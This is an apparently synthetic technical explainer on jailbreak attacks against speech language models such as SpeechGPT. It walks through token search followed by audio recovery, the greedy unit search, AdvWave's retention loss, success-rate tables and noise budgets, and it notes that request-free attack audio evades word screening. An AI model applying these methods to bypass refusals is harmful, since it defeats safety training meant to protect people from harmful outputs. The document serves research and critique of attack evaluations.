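# Attacks on speech language models that search for tokens first and synthesize the audio second

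## How speech becomes tokens, and why attackers split the problem

A speech language model takes speech as input directly, without a separate transcription step. In older voice assistants, a speech recogniser passes a transcript to a text model, so the text model never receives what the transcript leaves out, such as tone, accent and background noise. A speech language model retains more of the sound, which helps in conversation but also lets an attacker use audio patterns that no transcript would contain.

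Many speech language models convert incoming audio into discrete tokens, entries from a finite list, before the language model itself processes it. This conversion interferes with the standard attack on a neural network, which follows a gradient from the model's answer back to the input. Some attackers therefore search first for a token sequence that makes the model comply with a request it should refuse, then for audio that the model will convert into those tokens.

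### A spoken question inside SpeechGPT

*SpeechGPT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) described an early model of this kind, which remains a standard target for attacks. Suppose a user asks it a five-second question. The recording is a waveform of 80,000 numbers, 16,000 for each second. The speech tokenizer, which turns a waveform into a sequence of discrete tokens, begins with HuBERT (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021), a network trained to fill in masked stretches of speech from the sound around them. Seven convolutional layers shorten the signal by a factor of 320, leaving one frame for every 20 milliseconds, or about 250 for the question. A transformer then recomputes each frame's feature vector using the frames before and after it, so an attacker who changes the audio at one point also shifts the features of neighbouring frames.

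SpeechGPT's tokenizer next turns each feature vector into a discrete unit, a token that gives the index of the nearest cluster centre. The feature vectors come from a multilingual HuBERT that Lee, Gong and colleagues (2021) had already trained on 13,500 hours of English, Spanish and French in *Textless Speech-to-Speech Translation on Real Data*. They clustered its features with k-means, an algorithm that places a fixed number of centres so that each data point lies close to one of them. In their experiments, a thousand clusters computed on eleventh-layer features worked best.

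Discrete units track phonetic content fairly closely. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, calls them "phonetic tokens" rather than the more common "semantic tokens", because they resemble speech sounds and do not typically carry meaning. But the same word can produce different units. Lee and colleagues got different units from different speakers saying "parliament", and accent, silence and recording conditions also affect the units.

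In its last step, the tokenizer merges adjacent repeats. A vowel that stays in one cluster for five frames becomes a single unit, so the sequence keeps the order of sounds but loses their duration. The recorded question is now at most 250 integers between 0 and 999. At roughly ten bits per integer, that is about 500 bits per second, compared with 256,000 for the same recording stored at 16 bits per sample. An enormous number of different waveforms must therefore share each token sequence.

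To build SpeechGPT, Zhang and colleagues added the speech units to the vocabulary of LLaMA-13B, a text model from Meta, with one entry per cluster. Each entry had a randomly initialised embedding (the vector that represents a token inside the model). The model first learned to predict the next unit in 60,000 hours of unlabelled audiobooks, then to relate units to text using nine million transcribed clips mixed with text instructions, and finally to hold spoken exchanges using some 38,000 instructions with answers. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists its SpeechGPT target at 7 billion parameters, not 13 billion, a difference to note when comparing attack results.

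To answer a spoken question, SpeechGPT always writes a transcript of the question, then a reply in text, then the same reply as discrete units, or tokens. A network called a vocoder turns the units into a waveform by looking up a vector for each one, stretching the sequence to audio rate and adding a speaker embedding that sets the voice. Because the model decides what to say in text before it produces speech, attackers target that text.

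### Codec tokens

Discrete units discard most of what makes a voice recognisable. Codec tokens, which come from neural audio codecs, preserve much more of it. These codecs have an encoder, a quantizer and a decoder, and *Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025) explains that developers train the three together so that the decoder can rebuild the original sound. HuBERT's units come from clustering done after the network is trained, and no step in the procedure requires reconstructing the audio.

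One token per frame is rarely enough to reproduce sound faithfully, so many codecs use residual quantization. The quantizer picks the entry nearest to the frame's feature in one codebook (a list of reference vectors), subtracts it from the feature, and approximates the remainder the same way with another codebook. After Q rounds, each frame has Q tokens. *AudioLM* (2022), an early system that generated audio with a language model, represented a recording's codec tokens as a frames-by-codebooks matrix and its phonetic tokens as a single row.

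Mimi, the codec used by Moshi, is a current example of this arrangement. Moshi is a dialogue model that can listen and speak at once, and *Human-1 by Josh Talks* (2026) adapts it to Hindi while keeping Mimi unchanged. Mimi takes audio at 24,000 samples per second and emits 12.5 frames per second, with eight tokens per frame. Its developers trained the first codebook to imitate WavLM, a speech network comparable to HuBERT, so that it carries phonetic content. The other seven carry acoustic detail. In a plain residual chain, training the first codebook this way can hurt sound quality, because the later codebooks encode only what the first leaves over. *WavChat* (2024), a survey of spoken dialogue models, reports that Mimi splits its quantizer for this reason. At every step, Moshi's language model receives eight tokens of the user's speech, eight of its own speech and one of text.

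An attacker has more tokens to choose with Mimi, which produces 100 for each second of the user's speech, while SpeechGPT's tokenizer produces at most 50. The tokens of a frame in a residual chain also depend on one another, because changing the token at an early level changes the remainder that every later level has to encode. Using several codebooks per frame is common but not universal. *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens* (2026) lists WavTokenizer and BigCodec as codecs with one large codebook, and XCodec2 as one with a vocabulary of 65,536 entries.

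### Refusals, jailbreaks and the target response

Developers train language models to decline some requests, typically by fine-tuning them on examples of good and bad answers. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer such a request anyway. SpeechGPT is an easy target. Zhang and colleagues show it advising a user against deceiving their parents, but none of its three training stages is devoted to refusals. In *Audio Jailbreak Attacks*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2025) read it 60 forbidden questions in ordinary synthetic speech, without any attack, and it complied with 23 percent of them.

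Compliance is a judgement about a whole answer, and an optimizer needs a number. Attackers therefore fix a target response: a compliant opening, such as an agreement to help followed by a restatement of the task, whose likelihood they try to raise. Write the target's text tokens as $r_1, \dots, r_m$, the fixed text around the audio as $t$ and the audio tokens as $I$. The usual loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}(I) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(r_j \mid r_1, \dots, r_{j-1}, t, I).$$

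A low value means that the model is likely to begin its answer the way the attacker wants. Because the model produces text one token at a time, each conditioned on those before it, an answer that opens with agreement tends to continue that way. The wording of the target opening has to suit the model. *AdvWave* (Kang, Xu and Li, 2024) notes that SpeechGPT often repeats the question before answering, while Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio tends to answer at once, and that optimization works less well when the target doesn't match how the model usually answers. An opening can be improbable because it is badly formatted, whether or not the model would refuse the request.

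A model can also produce the target text without doing what the attacker wanted. Chen and colleagues, who injected false statements into models' answers, found that two models were more likely than the rest to correct the statement a few sentences later. Published work therefore reports an attack success rate, the share of test requests for which the attacked model is judged to comply, alongside or instead of the loss. This rate depends on how compliance is judged. Ma and colleagues judged mainly by hand, on ten questions per category, so a single changed verdict changes a category's rate by ten percentage points. Chen and colleagues report two rates, one for the exact appearance of the target text and one for the intended behaviour, which three other language models judge on most tasks.

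### What the attacker can see

An attacker who has the model's weights can compute gradients, which show how the loss would change if any continuous quantity inside the model changed slightly. Kang and colleagues assume this access for their main attack, and so do Chen and colleagues.

Ma and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, who has the tokenizer, the vocoder and the prompt template, and can learn the loss for any input, but has no access to gradients or parameters. They still call the setting "white-box", a term that most authors reserve for access to the weights. Assuming access to the loss but not the gradients is also a little odd in practice. Computing the loss on a chosen target requires the probability of every token in it, which an ordinary chat service does not provide. Someone who has those probabilities is usually running the model on their own machine, where the gradients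 are available too.

An attacker who can see only a model's outputs sends audio and reads or hears the reply, and doesn't need to think about tokens. Kang and colleagues attacked OpenAI's GPT-4o speech interface this way, using text jailbreaks converted to speech. They had a language model rewrite each request in response to a judge's feedback, with fewer than 30 queries per request.

### Why the gradient stops at the tokenizer

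The discrete step in SpeechGPT is short enough to write down. For a frame with feature vector $x$ and cluster centres $c_1, \dots, c_K$, the token is

$$I(x) = \arg\min_{i \in \{1,\dots,K\}} \lVert x - c_i \rVert^2.$$

To see what this does to a gradient, compare two centres. The feature is at least as close to $c_i$ as to $c_j$ exactly when

$$2\,(c_j - c_i) \cdot x \;\le\; \lVert c_j \rVert^2 - \lVert c_i \rVert^2,$$

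which describes everything on one side of a flat boundary halfway between them. Applying the condition for every other centre carves the feature space into regions with flat walls, one region per token. Anywhere inside a region the token stays the same under a small enough movement of $x$, so its rate of change is zero. At a wall it jumps to a different index, and no rate of change exists.

Suppose two cluster centres lie on a line at 0 and 1. Features at 0.30 and 0.49 get the same token, and a feature at 0.51 gets the other. An attacker whose feature is at 0.30 can't tell from the token that a boundary lies to the right, or even that one exists. The index's numerical value doesn't help either, because cluster indices are only labels. Units 500 and 501 need not sound any more alike than units 3 and 900.

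Gradient attacks rest on the chain rule, which multiplies the sensitivities of successive steps. Let $a$ be the audio, $x$ the features, $z$ the tokens and $e$ the embeddings that the language model looks up for them. Chen and colleagues write the chain in essentially this form:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e} \cdot \frac{\partial e}{\partial z} \cdot \frac{\partial z}{\partial x} \cdot \frac{\partial x}{\partial a}.$$

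Anyone with the weights can compute the outer factors, since the language model and HuBERT are both differentiable networks. The two middle factors are unavailable because the table lookup and the nearest-cluster choice are not differentiable. Kang and colleagues call the result gradient shattering.

The tokenizer does not protect the model, because attackers can substitute an estimate for the missing factors and optimize the audio in a single stage, as Chen and colleagues do. Codec developers overcome the same obstacle when they train an encoder through its own quantizer. *Discrete Audio Tokens* (2025), a survey, describes quantizers that let gradients propagate during training.

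### The problem in two stages

The alternative is to stop differentiating through the tokenizer. Let $T(a)$ stand for the full token sequence that the tokenizer makes from audio $a$. What the attacker wants is the audio that minimizes $\mathcal{L}(T(a))$. Since the language model receives the audio only as $T(a)$, two recordings with the same tokens have the same loss, and the attacker can treat the tokens as the unknown. The first stage, token search, is

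$$I^* = \arg\min_{I \in \{1,\dots,K\}^L} \mathcal{L}(I)$$

for sequences of some length $L$. The second stage, audio recovery, is to find

$$a \quad \text{such that} \quad T(a) = I^*,$$

usually with a condition on how the audio may sound.

Attackers cannot try every token sequence, since fifty positions with a thousand choices each allow $10^{150}$ of them. They settle for a good one, as they do when searching for a string of odd characters to append to a text prompt. Recovering the audio depends on the tokenizer and does not involve the language model. Some models share a tokenizer. The Hindi model uses Mimi, which comes from Moshi, and Kimi-Audio uses the phonetic tokenizer from GLM-4-Voice (Kimi Team, 2025, *Kimi-Audio Technical Report*). A method for steering one of these tokenizers would in principle work against every model that shares it, though each model would still need its own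 token search.

The drawback of splitting the problem is that the token search covers all sequences, while the attacker can submit only those that some recording produces. The best loss over all sequences is at least as good as the best loss over this smaller set, so a perfect token search gives a bound on what audio could achieve, and the attack itself may fall short of that bound.

An attack can fall short when the search finds tokens that no audio produces. In a trivial case, SpeechGPT's tokenizer merges adjacent repeats, so no recording can yield the same unit twice in a row, but the search space as written includes such sequences. More subtly, each HuBERT feature depends on the surrounding audio, so an attacker cannot choose 50 features independently, and no audio may produce some sequences of units. The set of reachable sequences has no simple description, so in practice the attacker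 tests a sequence by trying to produce it.

Even if a sequence is reachable, the recovered audio may produce different tokens. Re-tokenization means running the tokenizer on the recovered audio, and token mismatch is the difference between the tokens sought and the tokens obtained. A vocoder is the obvious tool for recovery, but Lee and colleagues trained theirs for realistic sound and correct unit durations, and neither criterion rewards audio that tokenizes back to the same units. The size of the mismatch has to be measured for each tokenizer and vocoder. The first-stage loss cannot be used to tell which errors matter, because it is computed for the exact sequence $I^*$, and one wrong unit may leave the answer unchanged or bring the refusal back.

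The audio may also sound unnatural. An optimized token sequence need not correspond to words, and a vocoder will render it as babble. If the attacker then corrects the audio by adding noise, a larger noise budget (the largest perturbation allowed) lets the audio match the tokens more closely but can make it sound less like natural speech. How much this matters depends on who is listening. In a jailbreak the attacker is normally the user, as Chen and colleagues point out, and has little reason to hide anything, so I would not count poor naturalness against the attack. It could be disqualifying when a third party plants the audio in a recording that someone else will play to the model.

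### Which models need the split

Some speech language models have no discrete step. Chen and colleagues sort the 13 models they attacked into three designs. The table lists their examples plus Moshi.

| Design | What the language model receives | Examples | Gradient from answer to audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete-token | Embeddings of audio tokens | SpeechGPT, GLM-4-Voice, VITA-Audio, Moshi | Stops at the quantizer |
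| Continuous-feature | Feature vectors, passed through an adapter | Qwen2-Audio, Llama-Omni2, Phi-4-Multimodal, Voxtral-Mini | Complete |
| Hybrid | Token embeddings combined with feature vectors | Kimi-Audio | Partial |

Attackers need to split the problem only when a model has a discrete step. In a continuous-feature model, every operation between waveform and answer is differentiable, so an attacker with the weights can optimize the audio directly. Nine of the 13 models are continuous, three are discrete and one is hybrid, so the two-stage problem concerns a minority of models, at least in that sample. In AdvWave, Kang and colleagues tested Qwen2-Audio and Llama-Omni as well as SpeechGPT. Chen and colleagues class the first two as continuous, so results on them provide little evidence about whether splitting the problem gets past a quantizer.

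Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* that a model's input representation determines whether token-level or waveform-level attacks are feasible, and they criticize earlier evaluations for ignoring this. Their experiments cover only Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal, which both use continuous representations, so they do not compare continuous with discrete ones.

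They also classify Kimi-Audio as a discrete model, which does not fit the Kimi Team's description. Kimi-Audio computes 12.5 discrete tokens per second from a single codebook, but it adds continuous features from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, to the token embeddings at the same rate. A gradient can reach the waveform through the Whisper features. This gradient is incomplete because the same change to the audio may also change which tokens the quantizer assigns, an effect the gradient does not capture.

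## The greedy token search against SpeechGPT

In May 2025, Ma and colleagues used both stages to attack SpeechGPT. They converted a spoken forbidden request into discrete units, appended more units chosen by a search, and synthesized the whole sequence as audio. SpeechGPT complied with 89 percent of the requests in their main test, compared with 23 percent when it received the requests as plain speech.

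The paper presents this as the first white-box attack on the speech input of an aligned multimodal model, but AdvWave had already attacked SpeechGPT in 2024 with access to its weights. The greedy token search differs from AdvWave in using only the language model's loss values, not its gradients.

### What the attacker needs

In their survey *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) follow Ma and colleagues in calling the attack "white-box", although the attacker doesn't have the language model's weights. They call U-TLSA, which attacks the audio encoder's internal representations, "gray-box", a term that would arguably suit both attacks.

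The search also doesn't quite match the access that Ma and colleagues assume. They let the attacker query the model with audio and observe the loss, but the search compares unit sequences without synthesizing them. An attacker who could submit only audio would have to run audio recovery for every candidate. In practice, the attacker must be able to feed units straight into the language model. That is easy on one's own copy of SpeechGPT, where each unit is an entry in the vocabulary, but impossible on a service that accepts only recordings.

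### Choosing the appended units

The first step is to run SpeechGPT's tokenizer on the spoken request. Call the resulting units $h = (h_1, \dots, h_p)$. Ma and colleagues then draw $n$ units at random from the vocabulary, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$, and append them. From here on only $s$ changes. At each position $i$ the search samples a set $C_i$ of $k$ candidate units, tries each in turn, and keeps the one with the lowest loss:

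$$s_i \leftarrow \arg\min_{c \in C_i} \mathcal{L}(h_1, \dots, h_p, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}, c, s_{i+1}, \dots, s_n).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the target response, as before. Suppose it is 2.10 and the search draws four candidates for position 17, with losses of 2.14, 2.08, 1.97 and 2.31. The search picks the third and moves to the next position with a loss of 1.97. If all four losses had been above 2.10, the search would have to accept a higher loss unless the unit already in place also counts as a candidate, which would ensure that the loss never rises.

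This kind of search is greedy because it makes the best available change at one position without considering how that affects later choices. It can get stuck when no single substitution helps but changing two units together would.

The method resembles Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a popular way to find text suffixes that jailbreak a model. As *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models* (2026) describes it, GCG also appends tokens and replaces them one position at a time, but it first uses gradients to identify the most promising substitutions at each position. The SpeechGPT search samples its candidates at random. If it draws 50 of SpeechGPT's 1,000 units, the chance that they include any of the ten best replacements is about 40 percent. An attacker with the model's weights could use GCG on the units instead. The tokenizer doesn't prevent this, because the search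 starts after it and the path from unit embeddings to the loss is differentiable.

The search ends when the loss and the model's answer indicate that the model has complied. Stopping at the first success saves computation, but the resulting sequence can be one that barely works, so a single wrong unit after synthesis may make the model refuse again.

Ma and colleagues attribute failed attacks to the number of appended units and to target responses that are too long and specific. A long target is much harder for the search to reach than a short one, even when both express the same willingness to help, because the loss adds a term for every token in the target. If the model gives each target token a probability of 0.9, it will produce an exact 20-token opening about 12 percent of the time and an exact 50-token one about 0.5 percent of the time.

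### How long the search takes

With 200 appended units, the search took 363 iterations on average, with category averages from 314 for hate speech to 420 for privacy violations. The amount of computation depends on what an iteration covers. In the prose description, an iteration goes through every position in the appended sequence. On that reading, 363 iterations amount to 72,600 position updates and, with ten candidates per position, 726,000 loss computations for one request. If an iteration instead updates a single position, the same search needs only 3,630 loss computations and doesn't complete two passes over the 200 units. Anyone planning a replication should check the released code to see which reading is correct, because the two differ by a factor of 200.

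The experiments ran on a server with four NVIDIA L40S GPUs. The search must start over for each request. Ma and colleagues claim strong "transferability across tasks", but they optimized separately for each task, and transfer usually means that a sequence found for one request or model works on another. They list transfer between models as future work.

Appending 200 units also lengthens the recording by at least four seconds, since each unit must last at least one 20-millisecond frame. That is nearly as long as a five-second question. Ma and colleagues say in their talk slides that 300 to 400 tokens are enough to jailbreak almost all harmful prompts, and that success approaches 100 percent without a limit on length, but the slides include no experiment on length to support this. A longer sequence gives the search more freedom but leaves more units to reproduce during audio recovery.

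### Turning the units into audio

Once it has the full sequence, the attack gives it to HiFi-GAN, the type of network on which SpeechGPT's vocoder is based. HiFi-GAN synthesizes the request and the appended units together. Ma and colleagues then add noise across the whole clip, run the tokenizer on the noisy audio, compute a loss between the units obtained and the units sought, and adjust the noise until the sequences match. Writing $v(I^*)$ for the vocoder's output and $\delta$ for the noise, they look for a $\delta$ within the noise budget such that

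$$T(v(I^*) + \delta) = I^*.$$

The noise is only there to correct the units. Its loss compares two unit sequences and doesn't involve the model's answer, so audio recovery could run without the language model once it has the sequence from the first stage.

Adjusting the noise requires a smooth loss, such as the distance from each frame's feature to the centre of its target cluster. AdvWave's retention loss is of this kind. A count of wrong units would be flat almost everywhere, like the tokenizer itself, so it would not show how to change the noise. An attacker who has the tokenizer can compute gradients of a smooth loss through HuBERT, so the second stage does not require access to the language model's gradients.

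Exact matching isn't always possible, because the tokenizer merges adjacent repeats. A random sequence of 200 units has about an 18 percent chance of containing at least one repeat, and a search that samples freely can create more later, so the attacker has to exclude or merge them.

Ma and colleagues argue that their method preserves the natural prosody of the request, meaning its rhythm and intonation, because the request's units stay unchanged. There is little reason to expect this, because the units keep neither the durations of the sounds nor much of the speaker's voice, so the vocoder must supply both. The units mainly keep the sequence of speech sounds from the original recording, and the noise then covers the request's part of the clip too.

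Feng and colleagues class the method as an embedding-layer attack, which they define as one that manipulates speech tokens or encoder outputs "instead of editing waveforms". This definition fits the token search well, but the second stage does edit a waveform, and a defender can look for traces of the attack in that waveform.

### Success rates in the main test

Ma and colleagues drew their 60 questions at random from an existing set, ten for each of six categories that OpenAI's usage policy forbids. This was few enough to judge mainly by hand. The table gives their success rates for the attack and four baselines.

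| Category | Spoken request plus optimized units | Optimized units only | Voice Jailbreak | Plot | Plain spoken request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Hate speech | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Physical harm | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Fraud | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Pornography | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
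| Privacy violation | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

The attack clearly works much better than reading the request aloud, since sampling error can't plausibly explain the gap between 0.23 and 0.89. The abstract says "up to 89%", but 0.89 is the average over categories, and the highest category score is 0.95.

In the text, Ma and colleagues give the plain request an average of 0.30, but its six scores in their table average 0.23, as does the corresponding row in their slides. Plot's average is 0.30, so they probably copied the number from the wrong row of the table.

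Smaller differences may be due to chance. With 60 questions tried once each, a rate of 0.89 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.79 to 0.95. The interval for a single category is much wider. Nine successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from 0.60 to 0.98, so the table can't show that fraud is harder to attack than hate speech.

Some of the scores also don't fit one try per question. Ten questions can yield 0.90 or 1.00 but not 0.95, unless the judges awarded half marks or the attackers tried some questions more than once. The procedure includes "repeated inference", which suggests repeated trials. The paper should explain how many trials each question received and how they count towards the score, because counting a question as a success if any attempt worked would produce a higher rate than averaging over the attempts. Every baseline score is a whole number of tenths,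 which fits a single try, so the attack may have had more tries than the baselines.

A model can also comply with a harmful request without giving useful help. In the example answer that Ma and colleagues print, SpeechGPT agrees to a violent request and then lists generic steps with almost no detail. This counts as a failure to refuse, but it is little evidence of how much a determined person would gain from SpeechGPT.

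### The spoken baselines

Voice Jailbreak is the strongest competitor among the spoken prompts. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2024) designed it for OpenAI's voice mode in *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o*. Its average success rate there was 0.78, compared with 0.03 for older text jailbreaks read aloud. It wraps the request in a short story with a setting, a character and a plot. The prompt is about 25 words long and takes eight seconds to say. The attacker must be able to talk to the model but needs no access to its internals.

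Voice Jailbreak reached 0.75 on SpeechGPT, and the optimized audio reached 0.89. If both methods had one try per question, the interval for the difference only just excludes zero. Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to the information their search gets from the model. This is plausible, but the search also gets hundreds of iterations on each request, while Voice Jailbreak uses fixed wording. An attacker who tried several stories and kept whichever worked might close some of the gap. Delivery matters as well. Shen and colleagues found that one of their prompts succeeded 73 percent of the time when they spread it over two turns and 60 percent when they gave it in one.

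The other spoken baseline, Plot, is the forbidden question reworded as a statement. In the original work, it is what remains of the story without the setting and the character, though Ma and colleagues describe both Plot and Voice Jailbreak as attacks that build fictional scenarios. It's unsurprising, then, that Plot scores 0.30, little better than the plain request. It is useful for showing how much the setting and character contribute, but it isn't really a separate jailbreak.

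The two weaker baselines average 0.23 (the plain request) and 0.30 (Plot) on SpeechGPT, the same averages that Shen and colleagues reported for GPT-4o. This could be a coincidence, since some category scores differ and the averages cover so few questions. But the two teams tested different models, and one used five questions per category while the other used ten, so a replication should measure these baselines again before relying on them.

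### A sequence with no spoken request

The most informative comparison is with audio that contains no request, which Ma and colleagues call "Random Noise". The name is misleading because only the initial units are random. They run the same kind of search over the entire sequence, with no units from a spoken question, until the model gives the affirmative response they want. Then they convert the units to audio as before. This attack reached an average of 0.83.

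A model can comply with a request it never received because the attacker's target response for each question usually restates the task. The search finds optimized units whose audio makes the model begin its answer this way. That opening supplies the topic, and the rest of the answer can follow from it.

Ma and colleagues conclude that semantically meaningful audio is more effective, since adding the spoken request raises success from 0.83 to 0.89. But with 60 questions tried once each, the interval for that difference runs from about 6 percentage points in favour of the audio without a request to 18 points in favour of the audio with one. Even with two independent trials per question, the interval would still include zero. Both methods faced the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison could be more precise, but it would need the individual verdicts. The difference also varies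 by category: scores were higher with the spoken request in four categories, lower in fraud and the same in pornography.

So the evidence shows that an attack can often succeed without a request, but it doesn't establish that including one helps. Screening the words in a recording of such an attack would find nothing forbidden.

The search also finished faster without the request, after 262 iterations instead of 363, and it was faster in all six categories. Ma and colleagues attribute this to not having to consider audio quality during optimization, but the loss in their token search measures only the target response in both versions. More likely, the fixed units of the request push the model towards a refusal that the appended units must then overcome. The category figures give this mixed support. Privacy violations, where the plain request never succeeded, took the most iterations both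 with and without the request, which suggests that their target responses were harder to reach regardless of the request.

### Voices and the noise budget

Ma and colleagues tested whether the speaker matters by repeating the attack with requests in three synthetic voices from OpenAI. The average success rate was 0.91 for Fable, a neutral voice, and 0.88 for both Nova, a female voice, and Onyx, a male voice. They conclude that the attack is robust to speaker identity.

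The design doesn't test that very directly. All three recordings pass through the tokenizer, and the vocoder then synthesizes new audio from the units. If the vocoder uses the same speaker embedding each time, SpeechGPT receives the vocoder's voice in all three cases. The original speaker can affect only which units the request starts with. The experiment supports the more limited claim that the search works with slightly different unit sequences for the same words. None of the three sets of category scores matches the main result, so the 0.89 presumably comes from another run. Chance could easily produce a spread from 0.88 to 0.91.

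The noise-budget experiment gives more information about the second stage. Ma and colleagues vary the largest perturbation allowed and measure the success rate and what they call reverse loss, the remaining difference between the target units and the units the audio yields. The success rate rises with the budget, whether or not the audio contains a spoken request. When it does, the success rate exceeds 93 percent at a budget of 0.1. The reverse loss drops sharply once the budget exceeds 0.04.

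Ma and colleagues think a larger noise budget lets the model produce the jailbreak response with more confidence. They optimize the noise only to correct units, which suggests that extra budget can help by reducing token mismatch, so that SpeechGPT receives a sequence closer to the one the search found. Below a budget of 0.04, the noise is too weak to move enough features across cluster boundaries, so the attack cannot turn a good token sequence into suitable audio.

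The same experiment shows that adjustment does not always continue until the sequences match. When the reverse loss stays high, the sequences evidently still differ, but the attacker submits the audio anyway. Some of these clips succeed, so SpeechGPT tolerates some mismatch, though it is hard to tell how much from a loss value. The share of wrong units at each budget would be easier to interpret, as would the success rate for the exact units before synthesis. Together, these two figures would show whether the 11 percent of failures in the main test come from the search or from the audio.

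A noise budget of 0.1 may be quite audible. If it limits each sample on the usual scale from −1 to 1, the noise can reach 10% of the maximum amplitude, and a budget of 0.04 would still allow 4%. In quiet speech, noise at either level could be nearly as loud as the speech.

### Sound quality

Ma and colleagues assessed the attack audio with NISQA, a neural network that predicts how listeners would rate the quality of a speech recording. It predicts an overall score as well as noisiness, coloration (changes in the tone of the sound), discontinuity and loudness. Mittag, Naderi and colleagues (*NISQA*, 2021) trained and evaluated it on 81 datasets. They built it mainly for distortions in communication networks, such as a poor telephone connection, so vocoder babble under optimized noise is an unusual input for it.

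The audio with a spoken request scored consistently higher for sound quality than the audio without one. Ma and colleagues see a correlation between meaningful content, sound quality and success, and suggest that better audio may make the attack more effective. The comparison can't separate these factors. The spoken request adds several seconds of recognisable speech that the other clips lack, which could raise the quality score even if the appended units sounded equally bad in both sets. The difference in success may also be due to chance, given the intervals above. Testing the effect of quality would require varying it while keeping the units the same.

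The scores also don't show how natural the audio sounds in absolute terms, since beating pure babble is a low standard. Ma and colleagues promise "natural-sounding audio" in their introduction, but they acknowledge under future work that fidelity suffers and the sound still needs improvement. They also leave playback through a loudspeaker in a real room for later testing, so their results apply to audio that the attacker supplies to the model as a file.

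They explain the lost fidelity by saying that the "global clustering of audio tokens" often forces them to apply noise to the entire sequence. The clustering itself handles each frame separately, but each unit also depends on the surrounding audio because HuBERT's features do. Appending four seconds of babble can therefore change the units of the request before it, and correcting one frame can disturb others. Even without the babble, the vocoder may fail to reproduce the request's units. Noise confined to the appended part could not directly repair these errors, so the noise ends up over the spoken request as well.

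## AdvWave and its retention loss

Kang and colleagues published AdvWave in December 2024, five months before the greedy search appeared. They call the token search Phase I and the audio recovery Phase II. In Phase II, the attacker uses the retention loss to adjust a waveform until each frame's feature falls in the cluster for that frame's target token.

AdvWave also words the target response to suit each model, and uses a classifier to push the added sound towards something like a car horn. A revised version of the paper, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, gives a little more detail on Phase I and renames the retention loss an "alignment loss" without changing its formula.

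### What the paper specifies about Phase I

The Phase I loss is the cross-entropy loss $\mathcal{L}(I)$ defined earlier, and the text tokens around the audio stay fixed. In the preprint, the attacker may change any audio token. The ICLR version adds that the attacker only appends a suffix and leaves the tokens of the spoken request unchanged. Kang and colleagues explain that attacks on text models, such as GCG, also append a suffix, and that editing the request might change its meaning. The model might then answer a harmless question, and the attacker would wrongly count a success.

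Kang and colleagues don't explain how to find the suffix in either version. Their reference to GCG suggests a similar gradient-guided search, but they never name an algorithm. They also leave out the suffix's length, its starting tokens, the number of candidates per step and the loss that the search typically reaches. Without these details, nobody can reproduce Phase I exactly or compare the computation it needs with that of the greedy search.

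AdvWave runs its optimization for at most 3,000 epochs and stops early if the loss falls below 0.1, but the paper doesn't specify whether this rule applies to one phase or both. In Phase I, the meaning of the 0.1 threshold depends on whether the loss is summed or averaged over the target's tokens. If it is summed, a loss of 0.1 means the model would produce the whole target with a probability of about 0.90. If it is averaged, as is usually the default in machine learning libraries, the same loss on a 20-token target corresponds to a probability of only 0.14.

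Another gap is that the units from Phase I don't determine how many frames each one lasts in Phase II. Kang and colleagues describe a tokenizer that assigns one token to every frame, but SpeechGPT's tokenizer then merges adjacent repeats, so the attacker must choose the durations before Phase II. A suffix of 100 units lasts two seconds at one frame per unit and six seconds at three. The choice probably affects how hard Phase II is, because speech sounds usually last longer than one 20-millisecond frame and HuBERT was trained on speech.

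The phrase "effective end-to-end gradient-based optimization" in AdvWave's abstract overstates the method, because no gradient runs from the model's answer to the waveform in either of its two phases.

### The retention loss

Write $x_j$ for the feature vector of frame $j$ and $I_j$ for its target token. The retention loss, as both versions print it, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \sum_{j} \max\!\left( \lVert x_j - c_{I_j} \rVert^2 - \max_{i \neq I_j} \lVert x_j - c_i \rVert^2 + \alpha,\; 0 \right).$$

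This is a triplet loss, which compares a point's distance from something it should approach with its distance from something it should avoid. Here the point is the frame's feature, which should approach the target's cluster centre and avoid another centre. The loss reaches zero when the squared distance to the other centre exceeds the squared distance to the target's centre by at least the margin $\alpha$, which Kang and colleagues set to 1.0.

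The problem is that the inner maximum selects the farthest of the other centres, while the tokenizer assigns each frame to the nearest centre. A frame therefore gets the right token only if its target centre is closer than all the others, which is a much stronger condition than being closer than the farthest one.

Suppose there are three centres on a line, at 0, 1 and 5, and the target is the centre at 0. A frame has its feature at 0.9. Its squared distance is 0.81 from the target, 0.01 from the centre at 1 and 16.81 from the centre at 5. The printed formula gives

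$$\max(0.81 - 16.81 + 1,\; 0) = 0,$$

so the optimizer has no reason to move the feature, although the tokenizer assigns it to the centre at 1. If the formula used the nearest other centre, the loss would be

$$\max(0.81 - 0.01 + 1,\; 0) = 1.80,$$

and its gradient would push the feature towards 0. The table extends the example to other features, all with the same target. Its last column gives the squared distance to the target, which is what a mean-squared-error loss would measure.

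| Feature | Nearest centre | Printed loss | Loss with nearest other centre | Squared distance to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 0 (correct) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 1 (wrong) | 0 | 1.80 | 0.81 |
| 2.4 | 1 (wrong) | 0 | 4.80 | 5.76 |
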